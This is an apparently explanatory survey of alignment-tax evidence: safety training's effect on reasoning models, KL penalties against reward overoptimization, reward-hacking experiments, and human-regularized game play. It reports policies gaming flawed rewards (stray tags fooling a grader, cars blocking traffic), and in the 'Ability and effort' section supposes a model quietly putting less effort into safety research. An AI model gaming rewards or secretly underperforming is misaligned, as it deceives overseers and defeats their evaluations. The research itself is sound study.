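Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding safety training to a model that already reasons this way. They started from s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on the ordinary assistant Qwen-32B-instruct, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples of how to handle harmful questions, using one of two datasets. DirectRefusal has a short, fixed piece of reasoning before each refusal, while SafeChain has long reasoning. The table gives each model's average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests and the share of harmful questions it answered harmfully.

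| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The model trained on DirectRefusal was less accurate than the one that never had reasoning training. It may have learned from the examples to think briefly about everything, including mathematics problems that need long reasoning. If so, the loss of accuracy came from the short reasoning in the examples and had little to do with safety. Fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short reasoning would help settle this.

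SafeChain lowered accuracy on all three tests, although its creators had reported gains on some benchmarks. Its effects varied between models. A DeepSeek reasoning model lost only 1 point on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, but its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain data, so training on it changed the model less. A third model, LIMO-32B, lost 8 points on GPQA, and its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

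Other researchers have since tried to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. It also cites a study in which shorter reasoning in the safety data gave a better trade-off, which suggests that brevity alone wasn't the problem with DirectRefusal.

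Some definitions now rule out a negative tax altogether. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that safety training "inevitably" causes. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it as

T = max(J(θ₀) − J(θ), 0)

where J is the reasoning score, θ₀ is the model before safety training and θ is the model after it. If safety training raises the score from 60 to 63, this tax is zero, the same as if the score had stayed at 60. A reader who looked only at taxes calculated in this way would never find a bonus, however common bonuses were.

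Sun and colleagues' method allows for a gain in reasoning. At each step it calculates one update to improve safety and another to improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety update that would harm reasoning. If they agree, it applies the safety update unchanged, which should also improve reasoning slightly. Sun and colleagues report that the method makes models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters safer without compromising their reasoning. However, the training also includes mathematics and coding problems, so a higher reasoning score would not show that the safety training had helped.

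### Alignment data in pre-training

*Alignment Pretraining* comes closer to changing one thing at a time. It trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same text, except that one model also received synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. Each model then chose between two actions in scenarios involving deception, power-seeking and similar risks. The standard model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with the added documents did so 9% of the time.

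The researchers gave all the models the same fine-tuning before testing their capabilities. The model with the added documents scored 4 points lower on average than the standard model, mostly because of lower scores on ARC Easy, a test of everyday science (0.74, down from 0.85), and PIQA, a test of physical common sense (0.55, down from 0.66). When the researchers added the documents only near the end of pre-training, the average fell by 2 points. Scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose slightly, from 0.35 to 0.36 or 0.37, while MMLU scores fell from 0.53 to 0.47.

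These differences are hard to interpret because each training run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, too many for the researchers to repeat the runs and measure how much scores vary by chance. The creators of the standard text had also tuned it to do well on several of these tests, so adding documents on any subject might have lowered the scores. The researchers trained another model on documents about misbehaving AI systems but left it out of their main capability comparison. If that model's scores fell as much, the alignment content would not be the cause.

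### Ability and effort

An aligned model could also do worse work without having lost any ability. Suppose a model has ethical doubts about some safety research, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring, and puts less effort into it without saying so. It might complete 60% of a set of coding tasks when researchers present them as ordinary product work, but only 40% when they present the same tasks as safety research.

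Since the same model does both kinds of work, lost ability can't explain the gap. A benchmark of ordinary tasks would miss this kind of problem, which would affect safety research in particular.

### Are aligned models the more capable ones?

The 2024 case for a negative alignment tax generalizes from before-and-after comparisons. Its proponents point out that GPT-4 is far more useful than its pre-trained version, GPT-4-base, as well as better aligned, whereas an alignment tax would have made it less useful. They also argue that companies will keep building powerful AI because there is so much money in it. A safety technique that also made models more capable would therefore spread by itself, because any developer who left it out would fall behind. They want researchers to look for such techniques, and offer RLHF only as an early and imperfect example.

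One critic replied that usefulness and alignment are nearly the same measurement here, since a model that ignores instructions is neither useful nor aligned. The critic argued for comparing what each model can do at its best. If there were a real tax, GPT-4-base would be hard to work with but would sometimes show great competence, given the right prompt and some luck, while the released model would reliably write code like a novice's. The most relevant results come from Bai and colleagues, whose large models did about equally well with and without RLHF when the prompt included worked examples. This test therefore shows neither a tax nor much of a bonus.

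A critic also objected that RLHF improves both alignment and usefulness only because raters usually reward both. The critic expected capability to rise further if developers told raters to ignore harmlessness, and the helpful-only comparison supports this, but only for helpfulness. The proponents accepted that it may be too simple to say a whole technique has a negative tax, but maintained that a technique invented for safety could still help so much that developers would have to adopt it.

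Critics also argued that capability gains from alignment work do not make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI. Suppose a safety technique adds 5 points to a model's score, but a developer can use it and skip the slower work of checking that the model is safe. The technique has a negative tax, but the unsafe model is still finished first. The proponents agreed with the general point, but said they were interested in techniques that inherently improve both capability and safety, so that developers would choose them over methods that bring similar capability gains without the safety.

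Another critic argued that alignment is still a tax if the same money would buy more capability elsewhere. The proponents replied that alignment might sometimes be the cheapest way to improve a capability, and InstructGPT offers some support for this. Ouyang and colleagues trained the largest InstructGPT model with less than 2% of the computing used to pre-train GPT-3. Raters also preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. However, they were judging how well the models followed instructions, so the objection that usefulness and alignment are being measured together applies here too.

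The most abstract objection is that a future system with its own goal would presumably achieve less of it if it also had to serve someone else's. The proponents suggested building other people's interests into the goal itself. They suspect that many social abilities depend on this kind of concern for others. If so, it could make a system more capable, but they offered no experimental evidence.

### What changes besides alignment

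Between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, OpenAI changed the training data, the objective and the style of the answers, and added a KL penalty. Any of these could raise or lower a benchmark score. We therefore can't tell from a before-and-after comparison whether the KL penalty helped, let alone whether it mattered that the reference model was aligned.

Ouyang and colleagues isolated the effect of the KL constraint in one experiment by varying its coefficient and collecting human ratings of the answers. With pre-training data mixed into the training, ratings were poor at coefficients of 0 and 2, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. A weak constraint towards the fine-tuned model therefore produced a better assistant than no constraint. But OpenAI had not trained that reference model to refuse harmful requests, and regularization is enough to explain the gain.

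## Experiments with KL penalties when the training score is an imperfect stand-in

Researchers can isolate the effect of a KL penalty by training the same model on the same flawed score with and without it, then judging both results by a better measure. The penalty helped in most of these experiments, but in the best-known one it did no better than stopping training early.

### A gold reward model

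Collecting human ratings throughout many training runs would cost too much, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people. This "gold" model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. Finally, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to score well on a proxy and tracked its gold score along the way.

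The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. It followed the formula

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. As an illustration, if a is 0.8 and b is 0.4, the gold score peaks about 1.1 above its starting level at a divergence of 7.4, and is back where it began at a divergence of 55. Larger proxies had a smaller b, which makes the peak higher and later. More preference data also helped, but Gao and colleagues found no equally clean formula for it, a gap that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out. The same curve fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's judgments as the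 gold standard.

Gao and colleagues ran these experiments without a KL penalty, then repeated the training with penalties of several strengths. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the policy's proxy score but did not measurably improve its gold score. The closed-form solution predicts the higher proxy score, since the best policy under a KL penalty has the highest proxy reward possible at its divergence.

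The penalty affected the gold score only by stopping the policy earlier on the same curve, which a developer could also do by ending training sooner. In the illustration, a penalty that holds the policy at a divergence of 7.4 looks very valuable compared with a run that continues past 55, but it has no advantage over a run stopped at 7.4. The same effect could explain why InstructGPT's human ratings were best with a small KL coefficient.

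Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. They used PPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy from its own recent version, so even their runs without a KL penalty had some restraint. They report that PPO's limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and say they don't know why.

Their results also show that KL divergence is a poor measure of how much optimization has taken place. With best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score peaked at a much smaller divergence than with reinforcement learning. A KL limit that is safe for one method could therefore be too loose for another.

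### A penalty compared with early stopping

In a more recent experiment, Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, using a reward model fitted to GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences. They used early stopping for every method, based on each run's win rate during training. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the trained models' answers to a set of reference answers.

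| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No constraint | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty added 4 to 9 points to what early stopping alone achieved. The training algorithm may explain why this differs from Gao and colleagues' result. Ackermann and colleagues made a single update from each batch of answers and did not use PPO's built-in limit, so their runs without the penalty were unconstrained. The comparison somewhat favours the penalty, because they tried several penalty strengths and reported the best.

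Gradient regularization doesn't use a reference model. It penalizes the size of the gradient, which measures how sharply the reward changes as the parameters change. At each step, it calculates the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, calculates the gradient again and uses the difference to steer training towards flatter regions. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty at all three sizes, so a model can gain this much without staying close to any reference model, aligned or not.

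Ackermann and colleagues also trained models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using a small language model as the judge. The judge had the correct answer and graded each attempt from 1 to 5. Without a constraint, policies learned to get undeserved high grades by adding stray brackets and invented HTML tags, and the true accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With a KL penalty, its accuracy rose from 37.5% to 55.5%. The alignment tax was therefore negative relative to both the starting model and unconstrained training.

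When a simple rule checked the answers, the same penalty did not help this model, which scored 72.4% with it and 72.9% without. The problems and the reference model were unchanged, so the penalty's earlier benefit must have come from the flaws in the judge. This is the result we would expect if the penalty acts as regularization, and explaining it requires no connection between safety and mathematical skill.

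The size of the benefit is less certain. Some of the fall to 1.9% may be due to formatting, because stray tags can make an automatic check reject an answer even when the arithmetic is right. For a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the penalty raised accuracy only from 20.7% to 24.2%, about as much as scores without the penalty varied between runs.

### Penalizing the states a policy reaches

A chatbot answering one prompt is an unusually simple case. A policy that drives a car or gives insulin acts many times, and each action affects the situation in which it takes the next one. A small change in behaviour can therefore have a large effect on the situations the policy later reaches.

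*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy, called the base policy. A score counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Requiring correlation excludes scores unrelated to the goal, and comparing against the base policy provides a natural threshold for failure.

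In one simulation, cars join a motorway from a slip road, and the policy controls a few of them. The true goal is a short average journey time, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, a higher average speed means shorter journeys. But a policy trained on average speed parks a car on the slip road and blocks everyone behind it, so traffic on the motorway never has to slow down for merging cars. This raises the average speed, but the drivers stuck on the slip road never finish their journeys.

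The usual KL penalty compares the actions that the policy and the reference would take in the same situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, where the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the reference each time and still stay close to it by this measure. Over time, the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize differences in how often the two policies reach each state, such as a given glucose level, and in the actions they take there.

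They also replace KL with another measure of divergence, χ² (chi-squared). If a state becomes 1,000 times as common under the new policy as under the base policy, its contribution to the χ² average is about 1,000, compared with 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, for KL. This makes χ² much more sensitive to rare situations, where the proxy is least reliable. Their main theorem is

G ≥ (1/r) [g − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

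G is the policy's gain in true reward over the base policy and g is its gain in proxy reward, both measured in standard deviations under the base policy. r is the correlation between the two rewards. When r is 0.8, g is 1 and the χ² divergence from the base policy is 1.44, the true gain is at least 0.35. If the divergence rises to 4 and g stays at 1, the bound falls to −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the base policy. Copying the base policy makes the bound zero, so a policy that maximizes the bound can't do worse than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that when a policy acts repeatedly, no penalty from a broad class that includes KL can give this guarantee if it is applied to actions alone.

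They tested the idea in five settings. Three were the traffic and insulin simulations and a pandemic simulation in which the proxy ignores the political damage from lockdowns. The fourth was a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The fifth was RLHF on a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, with a weak reward model as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and insulin in thousands. Higher is better, so among negative numbers the one closest to zero is best.

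| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

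(For the language model, which answers each prompt once, penalizing states and actions is the same as penalizing actions.)

Unconstrained training did much worse than the base policy in all five settings. The KL penalty on actions prevented the collapse, but in the pandemic and insulin simulations the policy ended up only about as good as the base policy. The χ² penalty beat the base policy in all five. In the traffic and insulin simulations, it achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation it achieved only 11%, perhaps because the best policies there are very different from the base policy.

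Answer format can't explain the gains in the four simulations, since the true reward measures journeys, infections, glucose levels and watered plants. But a developer should expect smaller gains than the experiment shows. Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the training so that reward hacking would occur without a penalty, which makes the unconstrained scores especially bad. They also chose the best penalty strength for each method by looking at the true reward, which a developer usually can't see. In the traffic simulation, weakening a χ² penalty on actions from 0.0001 to 0.00004 lowered the true reward from about −1.3 to −51.

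Chance also affected the results of the language-model experiment. GPT-4o mini compared the trained models' answers with the base policy's. The median win rate was 52.8% with the χ² penalty and 51.5% with the KL penalty. One of the five KL runs produced a model that won only 12% of the time, because it had learned to exploit the reward model despite the penalty.

The base policies were aligned only in the broad sense that people already wanted their behaviour. The traffic policy imitated a standard model of human driving, and the insulin policy imitated an engineer-designed controller. The tomato robot's base policy had learned from the true reward, with some random actions added, so staying close to it gave the new policy information about the real goal that the proxy lacked. In the theorem, a reference is good if the proxy is reliable under it, so a safer reference would help only if the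 proxy were also more accurate in the situations that reference led to.

### References that move

A fixed reference limits how far a policy can travel in total. Some newer methods let the reference follow the policy, which may only limit how fast it travels. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, combine the two. They give a share α of the KL penalty to the starting model π₀ and the rest to the current policy π_t. They prove that this is equivalent to a single penalty towards a blend of the two:

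π_ref(y) ∝ π₀(y)^α π_t(y)^(1−α)

Suppose the starting model gives an answer 1% of the time and the current policy gives it 25% of the time. Before rescaling, the blend gives it 5% with α = 0.5 and 18% with α = 0.1. An answer that was once rare becomes easier to reach as training makes it more common.

We can work out where this leads if the reward stays fixed. At each step, the best policy is proportional to π₀^α π_t^(1−α) exp(r/β). If training settles down, the current policy and the best policy are the same, which gives

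π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/(αβ))

This is the ordinary KL solution with the penalty reduced from β to αβ. With α at 0.1, the policy ends up where a fixed reference with a tenth of the penalty would have put it, but gets there in smaller steps. Even a small weight on the starting model therefore creates a lasting constraint. With α at zero, the reference follows the policy completely and limits only how fast it moves. The effective penalty after t steps is then β/t, as with reference resets, so it shrinks towards zero and the policy never settles.

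Experiments by He and colleagues are consistent with this. As they lowered α, performance improved and answers grew longer. At α = 0, the policy began to exploit the reward by writing needlessly long answers, 8% of which never properly ended.

Adding the blended reference to ordinary PPO, with little else changed, raised its win rate against the starting model from 80.9% to 90.4% on a set of requests for help. The full method, DAR, also replaces reinforcement learning with a form of weighted imitation. The policy writes several answers and learns to repeat each one, giving more weight to those with high rewards and less to those that have become much more common than under the starting model. Averaged over summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness, DAR beat the starting model 92.4% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the best rival. GPT-4 Turbo, which had no part in the training, judged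 these comparisons. Almost none of DAR's advantage came from harmlessness, where it scored 85.8% and the rival scored 85.5%.

The reference resets that Ackermann and colleagues tested mainly limit how fast the policy changes, rather than how far, because each new reference has any bad habits that the policy has picked up. In the earlier three-answer example, ten rounds with resets at β = 1 would leave the policy choosing the exploit 99.9% of the time. Yet resets greatly improved summaries in their experiments. To check whether the looser constraint was responsible, they kept the original reference and lowered β on the same schedule. This did better than a constant β but not as well as resets. They conclude that staying near the good region found in the previous round also helps.

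Resets did less well on AlpacaFarm. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole procedure three times with 1.5-billion-parameter models, resets beat a fixed reference only once, by 42.4% to 38.5%. That run had the most accurate reward model, which left the least to exploit.

Developers can also use iterated RLHF, in which they collect new preferences on the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that splitting a given distance d into k such rounds would raise the final gold score by b·d·log(k), assuming a and b stay the same from round to round. Going from one round to two would add 0.69bd, while going from three to four would add only 0.29bd.

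Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Gains shrank after the third round. The most reliable approach was to keep all the preference data and restart the policy from the original SFT model each round. After one round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds with this approach it stayed positive.

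Policies that continued from the previous round did much worse. Once they had overoptimized, new reward models did not help them recover, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Averaging each policy's weights with those of its starting point produced steady improvement, but not to the level of a full restart. Wolf and colleagues used a tiny KL coefficient, 0.0001, throughout, so they did not test the effect of the penalty. Their results do show that it helps to go back to a model that has not yet learned to exploit the reward.

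A moving reference can therefore raise true quality, but it protects the original model's behaviour only if it stays tied to that model in some way. None of these experiments tested whether the original model's safety matters, because none compared a safety-trained original model with an otherwise identical one that lacked safety training.

### Playing with people

Self-play, in which a system learns by playing against copies of itself, can also train it on an imperfect score, because doing well among those copies may not carry over to people. In an invented example, two drivers meet on a narrow road and pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Self-play could settle on either side, since both work perfectly among copies. If 95% of human drivers keep right, a policy that learned to keep left will pass them safely only 5% of the time. A KL penalty of strength λ towards a model of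 human drivers subtracts about 0.05λ from the score for always keeping right and about 3λ for always keeping left, so keeping right now scores higher.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses a model trained to imitate human players as the reference, then searches ahead for better moves. For chess and Go, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one at a time. At each position, the search follows the move with the highest sum of estimated value and a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves that are more likely under the human model, and shrinks as the search tries a move more often. Earlier work had shown that this procedure approximately maximizes value under a KL penalty towards the human model.

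Adding search made the models stronger and more like human players, because strong players think ahead and a model that never does so imitates them poorly. A chess model that imitated players rated around 1900 predicted their moves 53.2% of the time. Search raised this to 54.3%, but with the weakest constraint it fell to 52.4%. In Go, the corresponding figures were 57.8%, 58.5% and 57.1%. With some settings, the model with search won more than 90% of games against the imitation model while also predicting human moves better.

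These gains are measured against the reference model, so they don't show that the constraint makes a program stronger. AlphaZero learned chess and Go without any human reference and plays both at a superhuman level. A player needs little understanding of human conventions to win a purely competitive two-player game.

Diplomacy is different. Seven players compete for control of Europe, move at the same time and usually need allies to make progress. Jacob and colleagues studied a version without messages, in which players can signal their intentions only through their moves. Their algorithm, piKL, gives each player i the objective

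U_i = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ · KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

where u_i is the player's expected result, π_i is its policy, π_−i stands for the other players' policies and τ_i is the human-imitation model. The algorithm repeatedly simulates the coming turn and shifts each player towards actions that would have done better, while the penalty pulls it back towards human play.

piKL predicted human moves as accurately as imitation alone and played much better. It also did better against human-imitation models than two similar search algorithms without the penalty, which were poor at predicting human moves. This is a negative tax in the relevant sense, because the constrained search outperformed unconstrained search. Answer format can't account for it, since the result depends on who controls the board. But the opponents were models of human play, much like the reference itself, which gave piKL an advantage that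 it might not have had against real people.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended piKL from search to training. Its agent, Diplodocus, learned by self-play while staying close to a model of human play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than every other player who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third on a rating of playing strength. The tournament compared complete systems, so the rankings alone don't show how much staying close to the human model helped.

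Jacob and colleagues also tested Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, using a reference model trained to imitate humans. Search with a KL penalty toward that model played far better than the model alone and predicted human moves at least as well. This is again a gain over the reference, so it doesn't show that search works better with the penalty than without it.

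In the reward-model experiments, the reference mainly kept the policy away from answers that the reward model overrates. In Diplomacy it has another use, because it contains information about the other players that self-play doesn't provide. For this, the reference has to predict people accurately, including their mistakes and betrayals. A model of only the most trustworthy players might be better behaved, but it would predict ordinary opponents less well, which could reduce the gain.

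## Experiments with KL penalties when answers can be checked

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem or run code against tests. Such a reward has few errors for a model to exploit, so a KL penalty should lose the main benefit it had in the previous experiments. Ackermann and colleagues found this with school mathematics, where a model trained with rule-checked answers scored about the same with and without the penalty. Longer training on harder problems has produced conflicting results. A team at NVIDIA found a very small penalty useful, a team at Skywork found a larger one harmful, and several well-known methods omit it.

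In theory, a small penalty should hardly matter here. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, then with β at 0.001 the closed-form solution multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so the best policy is almost always right. It keeps the reference model's relative preferences among correct answers. If the reference solves a problem by algebra 30% of the time and by geometry 10%, and otherwise fails, the best policy uses algebra 75% of the time and geometry 25%.

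Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty should produce nearly the same policy as training with a small one. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that, in a simplified setting, training without a penalty converges to whichever always-correct policy has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. The closed-form solution with a penalty approaches the same policy as the penalty coefficient β shrinks. If a small penalty makes a difference when answers can be checked, it is probably because it affects the course of training.

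### Entropy collapse

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the policy writes a group of answers, and each answer receives an advantage:

A = (R − mean(R)) / std(R)

R is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

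GRPO therefore needs some variety within each group. Researchers measure variety by entropy, H = −Σ π(y) log π(y). For a choice between two options, entropy is 0.69 when they are equally likely and 0.06 when the policy picks one of them 99% of the time. In entropy collapse, entropy drops sharply early in training, and the policy settles on a narrow set of answers before it has found the best ones. If it settles on an approach that solves a hard problem 1% of the time, about 85% of its groups of 16 answers to that problem will contain no correct answer to learn from.

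A KL penalty can counter the collapse by penalizing the policy for abandoning options that the reference model still uses. How well this works depends on the direction of the divergence. Suppose the reference model chooses each of two options half the time, and the policy moves towards always choosing the first. The usual divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69). The opposite divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), rises without limit because it averages over the reference model's choices.

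Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, explain that GRPO's standard penalty has the average value of the first divergence but the gradient of the second. Because training updates the model using the gradient, the closed-form solution describes GRPO only approximately, and the penalty should protect variety better than that solution implies.

### A very small penalty over a long run

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's experiment, which took about 16,000 GPU-hours. The researchers started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to write long chains of reasoning by imitating the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, with the KL penalty coefficient β set to 0.0001.

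As training went on, the KL term could dominate the objective and leave the policy little room to improve. Liu and colleagues therefore reset the reference to a recent copy of the policy whenever validation scores fell or stopped rising. When they extended the first run without a reset, its score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, validation scores continued to improve. However, each reset also cleared the optimizer's memory of recent gradients, so we can't tell how much of the recovery came from the new reference.

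The reported gains over the starting model are 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming, 25.1% in science, 18.1% in instruction following and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains come from the whole training recipe, which also included varied training data, more randomness in sampling answers, and two components of a method called DAPO. One component loosens the limit on how far an update can raise the probability of an unlikely word, and the other skips problems on which the policy's answers are all right or all wrong. Some of the gain on logic puzzles comes from correct formatting, because the starting model put its answers in a box when the instructions asked for tags.

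In one experiment, Liu and colleagues compared plain GRPO with three versions that each added one component, either a KL penalty, DAPO's looser limit or an adjustable entropy bonus. Entropy collapsed under plain GRPO, and each addition reduced the collapse somewhat. They describe the training dynamics but give no benchmark score for the penalty alone.

In another ablation, they tightened the limit on how far an update could lower a word's probability. Entropy rose, but the model learned no better. Higher entropy therefore doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, so the evidence that NVIDIA's penalty improved accuracy is indirect.

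### A penalty that undid earlier training

He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how the KL penalty affects accuracy in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a larger version of NVIDIA's starting model, with a KL penalty of β = 0.001. They then continued training from the resulting checkpoint twice, once with the same penalty and once with none. The reference model was the original distilled model throughout.

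With the penalty, the divergence from the reference fell rapidly towards zero in the second stage, so the policy was losing its changes from the first. Its score on AIME 2024, a set of difficult problems from a US high-school competition, did not improve significantly. He and colleagues then trained all their released models without the penalty. The 7-billion-parameter release averaged 57.5% on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a programming test, up from 43.6% before reinforcement learning.

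Both continuations also had an entropy bonus whose weight rose whenever entropy fell below a target, so there was little collapse left for the penalty to prevent. The experiment shows that the penalty can do harm, but it doesn't rule out a benefit for a policy with no other protection against collapse.

Some of Skywork's other experiments suggest that such a policy may not need the penalty either. In one run, the researchers used neither a penalty nor an entropy bonus, and made a single update from each batch of answers before collecting new ones. The model reached 69.2% on AIME 2024 and 53.3% on AIME 2025, close to the released model's 70.2% and 54.6%. When they made two or four updates from each batch, entropy fell very low within a few steps and accuracy stopped improving consistently. NVIDIA made four updates per batch, so its penalty may have reduced a problem that fewer updates per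 batch would largely have avoided.

Other developers have left the penalty out altogether, as in DAPO, Dr. GRPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, three 2025 methods for training reasoning models. The usual argument, as Liu and colleagues summarize it, is that a model naturally moves away from its starting point as it learns long chains of reasoning. The success of these methods shows that good results don't require a penalty, but not whether a small one would have improved or worsened those results.

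### Does the starting model explain the disagreement?

Liu and colleagues argue that the case against the KL penalty often applies to pre-trained models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. A base model has to change a great deal to become a good reasoner, so a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour gets in the way. Their own starting model could already reason coherently, so they considered it worth staying close to.

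Skywork's result counts against this explanation, because its model was also distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the penalty still limited its improvement. DeepCoder, which also dropped the penalty, started from a model that wrote long chains of reasoning too. The starting model may matter, but it can't explain why NVIDIA and Skywork got different results.

The strength of the penalty and the resets are more plausible explanations. Skywork's β was ten times NVIDIA's, and Skywork never reset its reference model. By the second stage, the policy had learned a good deal that the reference hadn't, and the penalty pulled it back towards the reference. NVIDIA would probably have reset the reference at that point.

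The effect of a penalty doesn't depend only on the size of β, though. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train four Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each for two passes through the data. It compared a β of 0.05, 500 times NVIDIA's, with no penalty. The gain on the training task was similar with and without the penalty, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. A penalty may have little effect in short runs like these and much more in long ones, once the policy has moved further from its reference.

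### References that follow the policy

If a fixed reference becomes a burden as the policy improves, a moving one should do better. Zhang and Ba use an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's own parameters:

θ_ref ← η θ_ref + (1 − η) θ

The fraction η controls how slowly the reference follows. In experiments with a search engine, the best setting was 0.99, with one update every ten training steps. At that rate, the original model's share of the reference halves about every 690 steps.

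They trained the same distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model as NVIDIA on 40,000 mathematics problems. The table gives its accuracy with one attempt per problem.

| Test | Before training | Fixed reference | Moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.6% | 40.0% | 44.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 27.7% | 29.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 44.6% | 50.8% | 53.9% |
| Average of six tests | 43.0% | 50.3% | 52.8% |

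The moving reference helped on all six tests, though the 4.6-point gain on AIME 2024 is less than one and a half of its 30 problems. Both columns of trained models include a penalty, so the difference between them measures the benefit of letting the reference move. Zhang and Ba's only reported finding on whether to have a penalty at all is that they needed a small one to keep training from collapsing when they updated all the model's parameters.

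Zhang and Ba's search-engine experiments give stronger evidence that the penalty itself can affect accuracy. They trained a 3-billion-parameter base model to look up answers to questions from seven datasets. Average accuracy was 31.2% with a fixed reference and 34.8% with a moving one. It then rose to 42.3% when they changed how they calculated the penalty. GRPO normally estimates the divergence from the single token (a word or part of a word) that the policy sampled. Zhang and Ba calculated it exactly for the most likely tokens and estimated only the remainder. The policy could then learn from the reference's probabilities for many tokens at each step, much as a student model does when it is trained to match a teacher model.

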